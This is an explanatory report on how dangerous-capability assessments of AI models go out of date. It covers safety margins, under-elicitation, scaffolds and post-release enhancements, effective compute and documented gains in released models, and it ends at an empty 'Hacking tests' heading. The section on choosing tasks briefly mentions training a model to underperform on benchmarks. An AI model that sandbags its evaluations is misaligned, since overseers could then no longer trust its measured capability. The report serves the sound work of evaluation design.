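# Safety margins and capability growth between and after AI assessments

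## Why an assessment result goes out of date

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model could help someone do severe harm, or could do it on its own. The company that built the model usually runs the tests, sometimes with outside experts. The model is a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It has learned from text and other data to write, to program and, when other software connects it to tools, to act on a computer. Testers can't let a model build a weapon to see whether it succeeds, so they give it tasks that stand in for parts of the job and count how many it gets right.

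OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company does this in the areas it watches most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and for each one it chooses beforehand a score that would indicate the model may have become dangerous. Slower and more expensive work can follow, such as having experts try to get harmful help from the model or running studies in a real laboratory. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

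The score is used to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets one such threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development. Strong safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users such as biologists, which is a reason not to impose them on a model too weak to do the harm. Setting the threshold early also makes it harder to justify abandoning it once a profitable model has reached it.

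### One model, one scaffold, one budget, one date

When a developer announces that its model tested below the threshold, that result depends on the conditions of the test, just as a runner's time over a mile depends on the track, the shoes and the day. It is not a fixed property of the model, like its size.

An assessment result goes out of date partly because developers keep changing their models. They also save versions during training, called checkpoints. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but this finding covers only the model "up to version 06-17".

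A model's results also depend on its scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model may fail at a task when it can only answer one question at a time, but finish it when it can run code, read the error message and try again.

The budget has two parts: the testers' time and inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than learning. Testers need time for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task through prompting, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. With another month, they would often get better results. *Gemini 2.5* reports that on a set of machine-learning research tasks, the average result of Google's model fell short of the human baseline, but on two tasks its best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts. A user who can pay for many attempts and tell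 good ones from bad ones gets results closer to the best than to the average.

The date of an assessment matters because the techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities all keep improving. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, found that elicitation made much more difference than the choice between model versions on certain tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites this result.

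A careful developer therefore forecasts what a model could do after testing, as well as reporting that it failed the tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, required testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This forecast covered techniques that nobody had yet applied to the model but that a moderately resourced group could use. Anthropic also allowed for someone fine-tuning or stealing the model in the months after the test. The company acknowledged in a footnote that estimating such future effects was very difficult.

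### How capability rises over a model's life

The main training run, or pre-training, is where most of the money goes. The network works through an enormous body of data and adjusts its parameters to predict it better. Capability rises with the computation spent, with the data and with better algorithms. A developer who tests a checkpoint halfway through has a result for a model that the ongoing run is already leaving behind. (Developers often track this growth as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.)

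Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, can add a good deal of capability for little money. Fine-tuning is additional training on a much smaller set of data, often to bring out a particular skill. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing cost of fine-tuning typically below 1% of the cost of the original training. This figure is rough because it is based on other researchers' published results rather than new experiments, and it leaves out labour. By 2025, OpenAI reported that advances in reasoning let it unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often as a result.

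At release the parameters may stay exactly as they were, but the number of people looking for better ways to use them jumps. Davidson and colleagues sort what such people can do into five kinds:

- teaching the model to use a tool, such as a web browser;
- writing better prompts, for instance with a few solved examples;
- building a scaffold that divides a task among several copies of the model;
- generating many candidate solutions and choosing the best;
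- producing better data for fine-tuning.

These techniques are called post-training enhancements. Users can combine them, and many require no fine-tuning. Few organisations could afford a frontier training run even in 2023, when the estimated computing cost for GPT-4 was about $50 million, but a great many can afford an enhancement. After release, the relevant techniques therefore include any that users come up with, not just those that one team of testers listed.

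The developer's own product updates add to the growth. The developer may give the model a memory that lasts between sessions, let it work for longer, or let customers fine-tune it. OpenAI says that enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant new features can make an earlier capability report no longer applicable. It says the same of small updates, and of smaller models distilled from a larger one, if they bring an unexpectedly large gain.

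How long new techniques can keep making an assessment outdated depends on who holds the model's parameters. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it, and after that no one can apply new techniques to it unless someone has stolen a copy. With an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, no one can recall the copies, and anyone who kept one can use every enhancement invented in later years. The assessment has to account for this from the start. OpenAI gives fine-tuning the model during the assessment as an example of what its testers should do if the company plans to release the weights.

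The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act, follows much the same model life cycle. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or the tools a model can use.

### What a margin has to cover

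If capability can rise after the test, a score just under the threshold gives little assurance that the model will stay under it, so a developer needs to leave a gap between the score and the threshold. Four things can use up that gap.

Some of the capability that appears after an assessment was already there during it, but the testers missed it. This is headroom, the capability a model could still show with better elicitation than the testers used. More work during the assessment could have reduced it, since headroom can come from simple omissions. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year of assessments and found that some had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (take several answers and keep the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (have the model reason step by step before it answers). The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated capability,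 and began to track such gaps systematically.

An assessment cannot measure capability that is added later, for example by a scaffold that nobody has written yet. The developer can only predict it from past trends and its own plans. In the same review, Anthropic conceded that its techniques did not yet allow confident predictions of this kind, and that in one area it had relied on empirical observations and rough guesses instead.

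A warning also takes time to act on. Testing alone may take weeks. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment and the decision on it within about a month of the event that called for one. Building safeguards takes longer, and capability keeps growing in the meantime. Google acted in 2025 before its model had reached any critical level. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model's cyber skills had risen markedly over earlier Gemini models, and that the company responded with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. OpenAI had a smaller margin in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra; earlier models had been rated High. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that preliminary evidence about Astra, a recent security incident and fast internal progress had added urgency to OpenAI's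 work on monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no finished safeguards for the Critical level, only a commitment to halt further development until the company had specified some, so lead time in such a case includes working out what the safeguards should be.

Measurement error adds to these three problems. A test has a limited number of tasks, the model's answers vary from run to run, and the tasks are stand-ins for the real activity. Unlike the other three, measurement error can make a score too high or too low, but among models close to the threshold, the ones that pass are disproportionately those whose scores came out too low. Assessments also depend on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder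 and rested on assessments more subjective than it would like.

Signatories of the European code promise a safety margin that takes account of several of these factors. The European Commission text mentions capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. It also includes the chance that safeguards fail or that someone gets round them, though this risk concerns the safeguards and not the model's capability. The code addresses lead time separately, in a provision that requires developers to take measures before proceeding when they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable.

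### An invented model through one year

An imaginary company tests its model, Larch, every six months on 100 cyberattack tasks. The company's capability threshold is 60 tasks solved. To be safe, it starts building stronger safeguards when Larch solves 50, and they take four months to build.

In January Larch solves 45. The company records a pass, with fifteen points to spare.

Larch's score of 45 was low by chance. With the same scaffold and prompts, it would solve 50 such tasks on average, and a model of that strength scores 45 or lower about 18% of the time. The testers also didn't let Larch check and redo its own work, which would have added another 5 points. A skilled user could therefore already get 55 out of it in January, before any of the later additions.

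| Month | What happens | Latest score on file | What a skilled user can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | First assessment | 45 | 55 |
| April | The company fine-tunes Larch for programming | 45 | 57 |
| June | An update adds memory and longer working time | 45 | 59 |
| July | Second assessment, with better elicitation | 58 | 59 |
| September | An outsider publishes a better scaffold | 58 | 61 |
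| November | The stronger safeguards are ready | 58 | 61 |

Larch crosses the threshold in September, and for two months anyone with an account and the new scaffold can use it without the safeguards the company had judged necessary. The company has kept to its schedule and acted on the July warning at once.

Each of the four contributed. An accurate reading in January would have been 50, so work on the safeguards would have started then and finished in May. Using the missing elicitation technique would also have raised the score to 50, even with the bad luck. Without the three additions, Larch would have stayed at 55 and never crossed the threshold. If the safeguards had been ready to switch on in July, they would have been in place two months early.

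The same story fits in one line. Let *T* be the threshold and *S* the score on file, *e* the measurement error, *h* the headroom, *g* the growth per month, *t* the months until the next assessment and *L* the months needed to put safeguards in place. The gap is wide enough if

*T* − *S* ≥ *e* + *h* + *g* × (*t* + *L*)

For Larch, the left side is 60 − 45 = 15. Growth was 6 points over the ten months from January to November, or 0.6 a month, so the right side is 5 + 5 + 0.6 × (6 + 4) = 16. The company was one point short. Because lead time is multiplied by growth, a delay that did no harm when models improved slowly can become the largest term in the sum when they improve fast.

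If the company had published Larch's parameters in January, the November safeguards would have protected only the copies on its own servers. The count of months would then have no end date, so the right-hand side of the sum would have no fixed value.

This arithmetic is easy only because every change is measured in points on a single test. A real developer has to judge whether a longer training run or a new scaffold added more capability. Test scores are a poor guide to this because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a 5% gain on one benchmark may reflect a bigger step in capability than a 5% gain on another.

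## Measuring capability growth in effective compute

Researchers get round this problem by expressing every gain in a common unit, the amount of training compute needed to produce the same gain. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. It is a workable unit because developers can count it, and because increasing it has improved performance across many families of models.

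Models improve through better training methods as well as more compute, so counting operations isn't enough to measure capability growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an analysis of more than 200 evaluations, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level at predicting text had halved every eight or nine months since 2012. At that rate, a developer using the same compute two years later would get a much better model. Effective compute takes that improvement into account. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective compute has risen by a factor of K when a pretrained model improves on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. For example, K is 4 if a new model is trained with the same compute as the baseline but performs as if it had been trained with four times as much.

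### From a test score to K

Anthropic planned to track this number during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. The company called the method an open research question and didn't prescribe one, but the definition implies a procedure. The developer takes several models that share a training recipe but differ in training compute, tests them on the chosen tasks, and fits a curve of score against compute. It then tests the new model under the same conditions and finds the compute at which the curve gives the same score. Dividing that compute by the baseline model's compute gives K.

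On a single test the curve is usually S-shaped. Weak models score near zero, strong ones bunch up near the top, and in between each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. If a tenfold increase adds *s* points, then a gain of *d* points corresponds to

*K* = 10^(*d*/*s*)

Suppose the new model scores 7 points above the baseline. If tenfold compute adds 10 points, K is 10^0.7, or about 5. If it adds only 5 points, K is 10^1.4, or about 25. Testing error widens this range. If the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 10 points, K runs from 2.5 to 10 in the first case and from 6 to 100 in the second.

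Under a policy that calls for a new assessment at 4x effective compute, as Anthropic's did, the steeper curve puts the trigger at a gain of 6 points and the flatter curve at 3. On a test with 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by 5 points, so the developer couldn't tell a 3-point gain from luck. Overestimating how much extra compute helps is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the developer will calculate too small a K and wait too long to reassess. The choice of tasks and baseline curve partly determines the date of the next assessment, so a rule written in effective compute needs to fix both in advance.

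Real curves differ about as much as the invented ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put 179 models on a single capability scale and measured how much three generations of Meta's LLaMA models improved with more training compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.46 units for LLaMA 2 but only 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1. The best models from any company were gaining about 0.55 units a year. That equals roughly 16x growth in effective compute a year with the LLaMA 2 slope, and almost 100x with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 slope less, but they found no strong reason to leave it out.

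Estimates of the algorithmic part alone differ just as widely. The halving time of eight or nine months means the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.7x a year. Ho and colleagues put the figure at about 6x, with a range from 1x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 60x by combining a different capability index with subjective weights for different levels of capability. Part of the disagreement may be impossible to resolve. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some improvements save more compute the larger the model, and the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference. A K estimated on small models may therefore be wrong for a large one.

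### Pricing an enhancement

The same conversion works for a tool, a prompt or a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues call the result the compute-equivalent gain and define it as C′/C. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute and the enhancement.
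3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match that second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One case involves a verifier, a model that rates candidate answers to maths problems. Its performance rose by 8 percentage points when people marked every step of the reasoning in its training examples, rather than a program checking only the final answers. Under the older method, a model with about 200 times the pre-training compute had done 20 points better. The 8-point gain is therefore equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8x.

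Because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, they could often give only a lower bound on the gain from an enhancement. For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20x. Most of the enhancements in the survey gave gains above 5x, and many gave gains above 20x.

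| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step | over 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Toolformer | over 20x on factual, maths and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Verification: a fine-tuned copy picks the best of 100 answers | over 26x on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200x |
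| LATS: a scaffold that tries, tests and revises solutions | over 10x on a programming benchmark | none | about 80x |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and several are probably too high. The chain-of-thought estimate relies on a comparison with a very large Google model that was trained on too little data for its size. Better training would have made that model a stronger baseline, and the gain from chain-of-thought would have looked smaller. Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that favor their own techniques.

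Maths fine-tuning shows how badly the conversion can go wrong. Google researchers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers and took the most common of its answers to each problem. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, and put the gain at 6x on a set of school maths problems and at 1,200,000x on MATH, a harder set. They found some of their estimates implausible. A figure as large as the second can mean that extra pre-training compute barely helps on the test, as with the flatter curve above.

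A developer also cannot multiply the gains together. Doing so for chain of thought, tools and verification would give more than 4,600x, but Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several enhancements serve the same task. They had too little data to say how steep those diminishing returns are. Anyone setting a margin therefore lacks an estimate of the combined gain, even though an attacker will combine techniques.

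The main later measurement is of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve to OpenAI's GPT series and places o1, the company's first reasoning model, on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, o1 at its high setting performed like a version of GPT-4o with about 9 times the pre-training compute. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of 10x. Epoch AI calls these numbers highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

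Controlled experiments would be better evidence. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes experiments in which researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without particular algorithms, then compared how much compute each version needed to predict web text equally well. But the algorithms changed the main training run, and the model had about 165 million parameters, so a developer can learn little from the results about what a scaffold adds to a frontier model.

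### Operations or performance

Regulators have mostly set thresholds in raw training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. In an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that raw training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Between GPT-4o and o1-high, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If OpenAI had used the same amount for more pre-training, performance would barely have changed.

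Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code add capability with no training compute.

This argument applies less to effective compute than to a raw count, because effective compute measures performance. By the figures above, o1-high had at most about 1.1 times GPT-4o's raw training compute, but 9 times its effective compute on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic's version would have captured less of this difference, because the company planned to track effective compute during pre-training, and reasoning training comes afterwards. It accounted for fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds by calendar time because it had no metric for them.

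To include these gains, a developer has to test the finished model with its scaffold and state how much computation it may use per answer. The same model can have quite different values of K depending on that amount. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking, which multiplied the model's output 10 to 20 times.

Some gains can't be meaningfully converted into effective compute. No amount of pre-training lets a bare language model browse the web or run a program, so there is no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text) as a change that efficiency figures can't really capture. Very large factors are hypothetical, because there isn't enough text in the world for the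 training runs they imply.

Raw compute is still useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it as a first filter to decide which models need scrutiny, and using capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. Effective compute is suited to the narrower purpose of judging how much more capable a model has become since its last full assessment, provided the developer measures it on the right tasks.

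### Choosing the tasks

Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is based on. Prediction error on text falls smoothly as compute grows and is easy to measure, but it indicates little about what a model could help someone do. Skill benchmarks relate more closely to real harm, but their scores show more sudden jumps, and a company can choose the benchmarks that suit it or train a model to underperform on them.

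More pre-training tends to improve many skills, whereas many enhancements improve only one or two. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, gained more than 3,900x in effective compute at following instructions, more than 130x on three other language tests and nothing on many others. A single K for a model therefore means little unless the developer says which tasks it covers.

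Averaging test scores can hide the growth a safety team is looking for. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points on each of ten equally weighted tests, and fine-tuning raises the virology score by 10 points but leaves the other nine unchanged. K is 10 for virology but only 1.26 for the average, which has risen by one point. A rule that requires a new assessment when K for the average reaches 4 would not be triggered. Calculating K separately for each kind of harm and acting on the highest value would be safer.

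Converting scores to effective compute becomes unstable near the top of a test. At 95% on the hardest MATH problems, o1-high was on the flat end of the curve, where one more point can correspond to an enormous amount of compute. Wrong answer keys on a few questions can also limit the highest score a model can get. Developers then need a harder test and a way to connect its results with the old ones.

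### Calendar time, indices and time horizons

A developer can track calendar time without testing its models. Anthropic assumed that six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation would be enough to justify a new assessment, whatever those methods had achieved. But progress isn't steady. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.35 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, so six months brought almost twice as much growth after that date as before it.

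The scale comes from a method for joining benchmarks together. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then adjusts them all until they fit the known scores as closely as possible:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. They can also add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on older ones.

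The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to new results as they come in. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its September 2026 page about GPT-6 Astra gives that model a score of 167 and estimates recent growth at about 14 points a year. Individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about as wide as half a year's growth.

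The index is also too general to measure danger on its own. Its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and one number can't represent models with different strengths. Claude models do better at programming than their overall capability predicts, and worse at guessing where a photograph was taken. A developer can build an index from its own tests, but its scores then can't be compared with those from other indexes. *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page, reports that Anthropic builds its index mostly from internal benchmarks, and that the resulting scores don't match Epoch's public ones.

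METR's time horizon is easier to picture. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. By May 2026 it had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Past that point a developer can't tell whether the horizon has doubled again, so a rule based on doublings stops working for the strongest models. A model's measured horizon can also change when the model hasn't. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

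These units can be roughly converted into one another. In the fits by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 0.19 units of capability. That equals about 3x effective compute at the average LLaMA slope (2.6x to 4.8x across the three generations), or about four months of progress at the 2025 pace. When the Epoch index began, Epoch AI equated a doubling of the time horizon with about 5 points. If that still held, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would mean a horizon roughly ten times as long, or about a day and a half of continuous work. METR's current tasks are too short to check this.

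Epoch AI's figures show progress speeding up in 2024, by 90% on the index and 40% on the horizon. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared flaw in measurement could explain both results, since developers build models with benchmarks in mind. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems. The essay also argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on the index, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in capability. A developer can reduce that uncertainty by checking any growth figure against tasks related to the threat it is worried about, though it would have to build and maintain those tasks.

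## Documented capability gains in models already released

Most of the gains quantified so far come from comparing one model with another. Someone setting a safety margin also needs to know how much a single model has improved since its release. Two published scores show this only if the weights were the same both times, the tasks and grading were the same, and the score rose because of something people did after the release, such as writing a better scaffold. Few published results pass this fixed-weights test, and several that appear to show growth fail it.

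METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, changed twice because METR changed its measurement, while the model stayed the same. In January 2026, METR revised its task suite, and the estimate changed to 320 minutes. In March, it corrected the modelling assumption mentioned earlier, which may have lowered the estimate by as much as an hour.

In other cases the tasks stay the same and the model changes. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, which is breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the pass rate on the company's internal tasks rose from 55% to 79% when XBOW kept its scaffold but replaced a mix of Sonnet and Gemini models with GPT-5. The increase therefore measures GPT-5's lead over older models.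 To show that the scaffold had brought out hidden capability, XBOW would also have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks in a plain scaffold.

The result is still a warning to testers that the scaffold may affect which of two models looks more dangerous, as well as how dangerous each one looks. OpenAI had found GPT-5 about level with its older model o3 on hacking challenges, but XBOW got far more out of GPT-5 than the little it had got out of o3.

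Trend lines usually don't show how much a model has improved since its release. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That rise comes from new models, so it helps a developer predict the next model's capabilities but is little help in estimating how far the current one could still improve.

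### Programming, mathematics and puzzles

An early example is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, tested on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from popular Python projects. In the original set-up, a search program picked out the relevant files and the model wrote a fix in one go, without running anything. It solved 1.31% of the problems. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the same model a scaffold with simple commands for searching a project, viewing 100 lines of a file at a time and editing them. The scaffold rejected edits that contained syntax errors and prompted the model to try again. By May 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was solving 12.47% of the problems with this scaffold, at an average cost of $1.59 per solved problem, up from 13 cents.

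Much of this rise came from letting the model run commands. On a subset of 300 problems, it solved 2.67% in the original set-up, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. A tester who used the original set-up would have missed 15 points of capability, and one who used an ordinary command line would have missed 7. Some tools lowered the score. When Yang and colleagues replaced their search command with one that showed results one at a time, as programmers' editors do, the score fell from 18% to 12%, below the 15.7% the model reached with no special search command. With the replacement, the model tended to look through every result until it ran out of budget or room in its context window.

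*SWE-agent* also compares its 12.47% with a previous best of 3.8%. The earlier score came from a different model, Claude 3 Opus, so the comparison does not show a gain with fixed weights.

A more recent case comes from research mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of a problem to other agents, which search the literature, write code and review one another's arguments. Most of the agents use Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model had solved about 9 of the 48 research-level problems (19%) in Tier 4 of FrontierMath. In May 2026 Google reported that the full system had solved 23. Epoch AI entered the problems itself and the developers never saw them, so they couldn't have adjusted the system to suit those problems.

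This case passes only with reservations. One of the agents could call Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that reasons for longer, so the gain may not come from Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The full system also had up to 48 hours for each problem and could generate unlimited text, while Epoch AI's usual scaffold sets a hard limit on text. Comparing the two scores therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better organisation and how much from more computation. This matters less for a safety margin, since a determined user can have both.

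Outsiders sometimes get more from a model than its developer does. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, measured Gemini 3 Pro at 31%, for $0.81 a puzzle. Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45%, for $77 a puzzle. Poetiq, a small company, built a system around Gemini 3 Pro that proposes solutions, checks them against the examples and tries again. ARC Prize verified that system at 54%, for about $31 a puzzle. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq had announced its first results on 20 November 2025, the same month Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A developer that tested only its own strongest product would have underestimated what a customer could do for less than half the money.

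A later result on the same puzzles is harder to use to measure gains. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 72.9% for a system that generates answers from text, images and code and has a judge model compare them all at once. Land compares this with the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2%, which shows the system's lead over single models but not how much its component models gained. Land also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but that figure matches Poetiq's system rather than the plain model's 31%, so using it as a baseline would leave out the gain Poetiq had already made.

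Only part of Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench was a real capability gain. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025 the team that runs it published the 42% score, which used its standard scaffold. About a week later the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in a scaffold using Anthropic's Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms a score of 78% in that scaffold, and reports 95% after correcting grading errors and dropping a task that had become impossible. The 36 points gained from the new scaffold pass the fixed-weights test, but the other 17 fail it because they came from changes to the grading.

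Another reason the grading errors matter to safety testers is that a dangerous capability test with the same flaw would understate the strongest models' abilities most. The errors were hardly noticeable when the best agents scored around 20%, but Opus 4.5 often solved a task correctly by a method the automatic grader wasn't designed to accept, and its answer was marked wrong.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) reports no comparable gain from the same model and tool. It compares Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple scaffold that lets a model act, see the result and act again. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than chance. GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens (the pieces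 of text a model reads and writes) in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary score.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that CORE-Bench's standard scaffold suited Opus 4.5 badly, while METR's suited it well. CORE-Bench's may have fit badly because its detailed instructions had been written for weaker models. If this explanation is right, the 36-point gain reflects the poor fit of CORE-Bench's scaffold as much as the strengths of Claude Code.

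### Two scores for one model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to those puzzles, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly on it. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

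OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the deletion of old material with compaction, which summarises it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. This gain passes the fixed-weights test, though OpenAI ran the experiment and sells the service that provides the settings. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings.

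ARC Prize made a similar comparison when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both on the same hidden games, at several settings for how much the model reasons:

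| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard scaffold | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are two measurements of the same model on the same day, so the difference between them isn't capability growth. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard scaffold.

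ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard scaffold, because it tests every company's models under the same conditions. But a safety tester needs to learn what a user could get the model to do. If a company had set a capability threshold at 70% on a test like this one and used only the Standard scaffold, it would have recorded a pass at 7 points below the threshold, while customers using OpenAI's ordinary settings could reach almost 100%.

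The company couldn't correct for this by measuring the gap once and adding it to every later score, because the gap varied. For Astra, it was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 25 points, though that was measured on the public games. Anyone who tests in a neutral scaffold therefore also needs to run each new model in its developer's preferred scaffold. Cost was not an obstacle here, because the better results were also cheaper.

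Mixing the two scaffolds also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold and Astra's did not. On the Standard scaffold, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large but reflects a new model rather than a gain in one already released.

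### Hacking tests

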